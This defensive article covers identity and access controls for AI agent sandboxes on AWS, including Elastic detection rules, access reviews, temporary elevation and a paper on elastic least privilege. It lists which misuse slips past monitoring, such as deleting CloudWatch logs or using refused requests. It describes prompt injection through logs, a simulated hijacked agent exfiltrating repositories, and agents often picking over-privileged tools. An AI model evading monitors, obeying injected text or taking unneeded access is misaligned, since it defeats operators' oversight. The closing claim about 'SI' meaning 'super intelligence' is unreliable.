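When someone uses a stolen credential, the logs show the role's own name, so the name alone does not reveal the theft. In July 2026, Elastic, which makes software for searching logs, published a detection rule that looks for unusual behaviour instead, *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime*.

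Every five minutes, the rule searches recent CloudTrail entries for roles whose names begin with "AgentCore-" or contain "BedrockAgentCore". It excludes failed requests and requests to nine services that these roles commonly use, including AWS's model service, AgentCore itself and CloudWatch Logs. It raises an alert if a role calls any other service for the first time in seven days.

The rule works better with narrow roles because they have less normal activity that an attack could resemble. If the chart sandboxes shared a role with the billing job, and billing fetched a password from AWS Secrets Manager every day, a hijacked chart program could fetch one without triggering an alert. If the chart sandboxes had their own role and someone mistakenly gave it access to secrets, the first successful fetch would stand out.

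Elastic expects false alarms when a developer connects an agent to a new service. In the reporting service, each of the 40 customer roles would also cause one on its first use of storage, and another whenever the customer came back after more than a week without asking a question. Creating a new role for every task would cause up to 600 false alarms a day. The company can avoid these by adding storage to the services that the rule ignores for these roles. It also has to add its own role names to the search, because the rule would not otherwise match names such as `customer-17`.

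Several kinds of misuse would not trigger the rule.

| Event | Why there is no alert |
|---|---|
| Hijacked code copies all 500 of a customer's files | The role already uses storage |
| A thief reads the same files from another computer | The rule does not compare network addresses |
| Hijacked code requests a secret, and AWS refuses | The rule counts only successful requests |
| The role runs code in another interpreter | The rule ignores calls to AgentCore |
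| The role deletes a log in CloudWatch | The rule ignores calls to CloudWatch Logs |

Despite its title, the rule does not establish that anyone used the role outside its sandbox. Elastic leaves that to the investigator, who should compare the request's network address with those AgentCore normally uses. Elastic publishes no figures for how many attacks the rule catches or how many of its alerts are false.

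Ignoring refused requests is a serious gap for an operator with well-written policies, because AWS will refuse most of what hijacked code tries outside its task. A separate alert on refusals would close this gap. In the reporting service, a refusal means either the program tried something it should not have or the harness left an input out of the task contract, and the company would want to know about both.

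The contract also allows a more exact check than Elastic's. The harness knows the required permissions *R* before each run, so a monitoring program can compare every logged request with them and raise an alert if

(action, resource) ∉ *R*

This check needs no history, so it works on a role's first day. Unlike Elastic's rule, it would detect a program that read a second sales file because a bug had dropped the session policy. It would miss a thief who used a copied credential to read the August file again, so the monitoring program should also check the network address.

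Operators can also watch for the creation of new sandboxes. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role* raises an alert when somebody creates an AgentCore resource with a role attached, and it works with CloudTrail's default settings. It skips resources created through CloudFormation, AWS's deployment service, to avoid alerts about routine deployments, so an attacker who can use CloudFormation could evade it.

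### Secrets in the logs, and logs that code can change

Recording code and output also copies any credentials they contain. When BeyondTrust ran code that printed a role's credentials, the delivered log contained them in full. Elastic has a separate rule, *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime Prompt Containing Credentials*, for finding credentials in recorded prompts. A 15-minute credential has usually expired by the time anyone reads the log, but a third-party API key may still work years later.

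The harness can cause this leak itself if it passes the storage credential to Code Interpreter in the submitted code, because log delivery will record the credential. Log delivery will also record a sales file that the harness sends in the body of a call to Code Interpreter.

Recorded output can expose customer data even when nothing goes wrong. A program that prints a table of sales before drawing its chart puts the table in the log. If all 40 customers' runs go to one log, an engineer with permission to read it can see figures from every customer, regardless of the storage policies. The company should keep a separate log of output for each customer, limit who can read it, and delete it sooner than the service's log of requests, which can be kept longer because it contains file names but not file contents.

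Recorded code and output can also contain prompt injection, so an agent that reads the logs to help investigate should not have permission to change anything.

The sandbox's identity should have no control over the logs that record its actions, but some logging features make this difficult. AgentCore, for example, has an option to keep an agent's traces in that agent's own log. Classmethod, a technology company that tested this option, reports that the execution role needs the permission `logs:PutResourcePolicy`. This permission lets the role change which AWS services may write to the account's logs, so hijacked code might be able to interrupt log delivery. Elastic's rule would not detect this, because it ignores CloudWatch Logs. An operator who runs untrusted code under that role should use the shared trace log instead.

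AWS suggests storing logs of data events from AgentCore's Gateway in a separate AWS account to keep records organised. This also prevents an attacker who gains administrator rights in the sandbox's account from deleting the copies already delivered, provided no identity in that account has permission to change them. The attacker could still stop new entries, so the second account should raise an alert if records stop arriving while the harness is still starting runs.

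## Reviewing, extending and withdrawing access

Logs can show what an identity did, but not why it holds each permission. If a role may read a folder of reference files, a reviewer can't judge that permission without knowing who asked for it and why. The operator should therefore record this information when granting the permission, so that every later review can start from it.

Suppose again that the reporting service's generated code reads storage directly, with one role per customer. In October 2026, the record for customer 17's role might look like this.

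| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | R. Lindqvist, reporting team |
| Purpose | Draw charts from customer 17's sales files |
| Allowed callers | The harness, acting for customer 17's employees |
| Permission: read the sales folder | An employee may ask about any of the 500 files |
| Permission: write to the charts folder | Save the finished chart |
| Permission: delete from the charts folder | Remove charts from failed runs |
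| Permission: read the shared reference folder | Convert sales into other currencies |
| Permission: read older versions of sales files | Reproduce last year's figures for the annual report |
| Expiry | March 31, 2027, unless the owner renews it |

A reason for granting a permission is useful if a reviewer can later check whether it still holds. For example, a reviewer can check whether programs still remove charts from failed runs, but "needed for reporting" would justify the permission forever. An expiry date stops the role from working even if everybody forgets about it. AWS roles have no built-in expiry date, so the operator has to enforce one, for example with a date condition in the policy.

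### One review

The reviewer compares the record with the last 90 days of logs and asks the owner about anything unclear.

| Permission | Used in 90 days? | What the reviewer learns | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read sales files | Yes | Every run needs it | Keep |
| Write charts | Yes | Every run needs it | Keep |
| Delete charts | No | The harness now removes failed charts | Remove |
| Read the reference folder | Yes | Programs read only the exchange rates, but the folder also holds a deployment password | Narrow to the exchange-rate file |
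| Read older versions | No | The annual report needs it each January | Remove from the role and grant on request |

If the reviewer had relied only on usage figures, they would have kept access to the whole reference folder and treated the older versions as useless. Keeping access to the folder would have been the more serious mistake, because it contains a password that gives access to the deployment account and, through it, the harness. The session policy normally keeps programs away from the file containing the password, but a bug that dropped the policy would expose it. The reviewer should therefore repeat the blast-radius calculation at each review, even for a role whose policy has not changed, because somebody may have put a new credential within the role's reach.

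Kazdagli and colleagues observe that cloud policies often start out sound and get worse as employees change teams and new services appear. They are willing to leave some unused permissions in place, and suggest that about 15% makes policies easier for administrators to understand without much loss of security. Leaving this slack is reasonable for employees with varied work. A sandbox role with five permissions is already easy to understand, so its operator gains nothing by keeping an unused one.

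### What AWS IAM Access Analyzer reports

Reviewing forty roles with five permissions each takes 200 comparisons, so an operator will want a tool for the first pass. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer can report roles, passwords and access keys that nobody has used within a chosen period, which is 90 days by default. For roles still in use, it can report the services and some of the individual actions that they have not used. A separate analysis reports resources, such as storage buckets, that someone outside the account or organisation could reach.

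Unused access is a reason to ask the owner about the permission, which may still be needed. If a task runs once a year, a randomly chosen 90-day window will miss it about 75% of the time. Likewise, if a customer asks for charts only at the end of the year, a whole role will look abandoned.

The lack of a finding proves even less, because the unused-access analysis works with services and actions rather than single files. If a role reads one file a day from a bucket of 20,000, the analysis does not flag its access to the other 19,999. AWS's tracking of individual actions has also mainly covered management actions, so the operator needs the storage service's data events to find out whether a role reads files at all.

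### Testing from inside the sandbox

A service might not enforce its policies as written. OpenAI's package service, for instance, renewed a read-only token as an administrator token. After changing a policy, the reviewer should start a sandbox exactly as the harness would and send test requests from inside it. For the August chart, seven requests cover the main risks.

| Request | Expected result |
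|---|---|
| Read the August file | Allowed |
| Write the chart under its assigned name | Allowed |
| Read customer 17's July file | Refused |
| Read customer 23's August file | Refused |
| Overwrite the August file | Refused |
| Ask the metadata service for credentials | No credentials |
| Read the August file after 11 minutes | Refused |

The July request would succeed if the harness had dropped the session policy.

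The tests should use dummy files, since an overwrite that wrongly succeeds would destroy a real one. The reviewer should also confirm that each forbidden file exists by reading it under an identity that has access. S3 returns "access denied" for a missing file if the requester lacks permission to list the bucket, so without this check a misspelt name would look like a correctly blocked request. For much the same reason, Corvic's test of its broker combined requests that should succeed with requests that should fail.

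Before removing a permission identified in a review, the operator can block it with an explicit deny rule for a few weeks. If a legitimate task fails, deleting the rule restores access immediately.

### Changes that should not wait for the scheduled review

If reviews take place every six months, a change made the day after one can leave the record wrong for almost half a year. Microsoft recommends mandatory re-approval when a workflow changes materially. In its example, a team gives an agent with a "Reader" role broad write access when it wants the agent to fix the problems it finds. Each step seems reasonable to the people who take it, and Microsoft describes the resulting growth in access as "quiet, incremental, and rarely revisited".

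If the access record says a role exists to find problems, a request for permission to fix them goes beyond that purpose, and the owner should have to approve a new purpose before anyone grants the permission. The team can then keep the read-only role and create a second role that can change only the resources that need fixing.

In IT-Online, Nicolas Blank advises companies to review access whenever a process, an owner or the underlying application changes. For a sandbox, several more specific changes should prompt a review.

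Tools can change after approval. Microsoft reports that a tool server using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, could silently widen what it offered after the company had approved it. The protocol had no way to detect this, but Microsoft says it has fixed this. An operator can save the tool's description at approval, compare it with the current one at every start, and suspend the tool if the two differ. This won't detect a server that changes its behaviour but keeps its description, so the tool's credentials still need narrow limits.

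New data can widen a role's access without any edit to its policy. If a role can read customer 17's sales folder and the customer starts saving payroll files there, the role can read salaries too. When a new caller starts using the role, reviewers need to compare the role's permissions with that caller's own. Adding a package brings in another supplier's code, which can access everything the sandbox holds.

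A new model may also use old permissions in new ways. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, lists "identity drift" among the risks of AI agents, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. Identity drift occurs when an agent's capabilities grow while its authorisation stays the same. An earlier judgement that the agent would never find a certain route may then no longer hold.

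Rerunning the tests automatically is usually enough after a package update, but a person needs to decide whether to allow a new caller or purpose. If every update required a full review, the reviews would soon become a formality.

### Temporary elevation

The role lost access to older file versions in the review, but producing the annual report in January requires that access. Temporary elevation gives a program an extra permission for one task and then removes it.

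1. The harness submits a request with the customer, the file, the reason and the time needed. It takes these from the employee's choices, as it does for a task contract.
2. The role's owner approves or refuses. For harmless and predictable requests, the owner can approve a rule in advance.
3. The harness takes on a second role, which covers older versions of customer 17's files, and adds a session policy for the one file. It cannot simply pass a wider session policy with the normal role, because session policies only remove permissions.
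4. The credential expires after 15 minutes.

The second role leaves the normal role unchanged, so there is nothing to undo. Editing the normal role would also work, but somebody would have to remember to reverse the edit. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism "becomes permanent access in practice".

Some tasks don't need elevation. In his interview with Help Net Security, Vinay Thakker recommends separate permissions for proposing and applying a change to a company's infrastructure. The agent can draft the change and run a trial plan, but the change then goes through the same review and release system as an engineer's. The release system holds the permission to apply changes, so the agent's sandbox never needs it.

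### Elastic least privilege

A general coding agent may need extra access several times in one task, and it can often choose between routes that need more or less access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, October 2026) proposes putting a price on extra access and showing it to the agent. The paper cites a test with 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose a tool with unnecessary privilege more than 30% of the time.

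In their design, an agent has a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more within an "envelope" that its owner has set. A trusted program outside the agent, the issuer, lends each permission for a limited time. It charges the loans to a budget that refills gradually, and withdraws all of them if the budget reaches zero. The cost per minute is

*ρ* = *s* × Σ (*h* × *w*)

where the sum covers every borrowed permission.

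- *w* is the permission's power: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration.
- *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time.
- *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination of access.

The main forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out of the sandbox or change something outside it. A session with one of the three has *s* = 1.5, and a session with two has *s* = 3. The issuer always refuses to grant the third. Once a session has read sensitive data, the read counts toward the combination until the session ends, even if the agent gives the permission back, because the data may still be in the model's context.

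Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the design with a short simulation, which they say is not an empirical result. The agent has a budget of 600 units that refills at five units a minute, and its user owns 48 private code repositories.

In the first case, the agent repairs a failing build. It borrows read access for 12 minutes and adds write access for the last six, which uses 93 units in total. Borrowing both at the start for 20 minutes would have used 240.

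In the second case, the agent reads hostile text with instructions to collect the private repositories and publish them. The agent gets temporary access to one repository a minute, reaching eight before the remaining budget is too small for a ninth. The budget runs out about 18 minutes after the first request, and the issuer withdraws access to all eight. The issuer also refuses the agent's two attempts to publish through a public repository, because the session already combines untrusted input with private data.

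The refusals protected the repositories' contents far more than the budget did. The simulated agent wasted its budget by holding on to each repository. Under the paper's formula and settings, an agent that returned each one after ten seconds could read all 48 for about 170 units. The authors note that the budget limits exposure rather than harm and that a disclosure can take seconds. They advise forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each use.

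The design's guarantees also hold only if every route to a service passes through the issuer. A forgotten key in a tool's settings would give the agent access that the issuer could neither detect nor charge for. Nobody has yet tested whether agents choose cheaper routes when they can see the prices. The question hardly arises for the reporting service, because the harness fixes the access before the model plans anything.

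### When approvals become routine

A person who receives many requests may stop reading them. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of their coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure does not prove that the users were careless, but it also does not show that they would have noticed a harmful one. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares the problem to attacks in which someone keeps sending a user login prompts until the user approves one just to make them stop.

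If 5% of the reporting service's 600 daily runs needed elevation, the owner would receive 30 requests a day. If most of them are for the same permission, the operator should consider adding it to the normal role. Parkinson and colleagues would have the issuer propose this change automatically and the owner decide, because frequent use is evidence that a task needs the permission but doesn't show that holding it permanently is safe.

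The remaining requests can be fewer and clearer. In the simulation, the issuer combined the hijacked agent's last 22 requests into one, so the owner saw a request for 22 private repositories during a job that only involved summarising public issues. The paper also recommends basing the explanation for a request on facts the issuer holds, such as the task and the permissions requested, because hostile text may control the agent's own explanation.

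Microsoft is building a guard for Azure SRE Agent that would send only doubtful changes to a person, based on the operation, its target and the evidence. People would have fewer decisions to make, and each would deserve attention, but nobody would see an action that the guard wrongly cleared. A company building a similar guard should therefore first run it alongside human approval and compare the two sets of decisions.

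### Withdrawing access

An operator may withdraw access because a project has ended or because a sandbox is behaving suspiciously. In either case, disabling the identity may leave credentials that still work.

An AWS role cannot be disabled directly, but an operator can attach a policy that explicitly denies every action. AWS checks the role's policies on each request, so this blocks credentials already issued as well as new ones. If other runs still need the role, the operator can delete the suspicious sandbox and then deny only requests that use credentials issued before the deletion. This blocks any credentials copied from the sandbox while allowing new runs to use the role.

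Cutting off the harness takes more work because the sessions it has already started under the 40 customer roles no longer depend on its own role, so the operator has to cancel them separately. The operator should remove a third-party key from the broker and replace it at the outside service. The operator cannot cancel some tokens and has to wait for them to expire.

After an investigation, or when a customer leaves, the operator should delete the role and any bucket rules and broker entries made for it. Otherwise, a rule that matches a role by name could apply to a later role with the same name. NIST also warns that agents may find "orphaned credentials" and use them to gain privileges. Blank suggests first listing every program's identity, owner and effective permissions, then removing any authority without a clear current purpose.

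Rehearsals show whether withdrawal works and how long it takes. A test sandbox can read a dummy file once a second while staff disable its identity, cancel its credentials and delete its role. The time until the last successful read is the real delay, including any period when caches kept accepting the credential. Someone who did not build the system should carry out the steps, because Blank advises being able to contain a program without waiting for its developers to work out how they deployed it. Microsoft adds that teams should practise reversing an agent's mistakes, such as creating a large batch of unwanted tickets.

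The company should rehearse withdrawing access in a separate cloud account. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (Yi, 2024) recommends separating test and production systems this way so that an error affects only one of them. The company should still rehearse once in production at a quiet hour, since only that will reveal whether billing or another service relies on the same identity.

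### NIST's controls and its work on agent identity

NIST's Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, covers most of these practices in two controls. AC-2, on account management, requires an organisation to assign account managers, specify who may use each account and with what access, and approve new accounts. The organisation must also monitor account use, notify the managers when somebody no longer needs an account, and review accounts at a set interval. An extension of AC-2 requires the organisation to disable accounts that have expired, no longer have an owner or have been inactive for a set period.

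AC-6 requires least privilege for users and for programs acting on their behalf. One of its extensions requires reviewing privileges periodically and removing those that are no longer justified.

The organisation chooses the review intervals. With annual reviews, the reporting service could follow both controls and still run 219,000 programs between reviews. The automatic tests and the early triggers are therefore more important for a sandbox than for an employee's account.

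NIST is working on more specific guidance. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The NCCoE asked industry how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and whether the data that identifies an agent should be fixed or last only for a task. The paper drew more than 600 responses.

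*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on October 27, sets out ten principles based partly on those responses. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles say that access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and that humans should be involved when the stakes rise. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products do not yet satisfy all ten.

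The planned result is a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products, but the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments on whether a demonstration is the right approach. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies must now use for AI.) In September, NIST (2026) finalized related guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.
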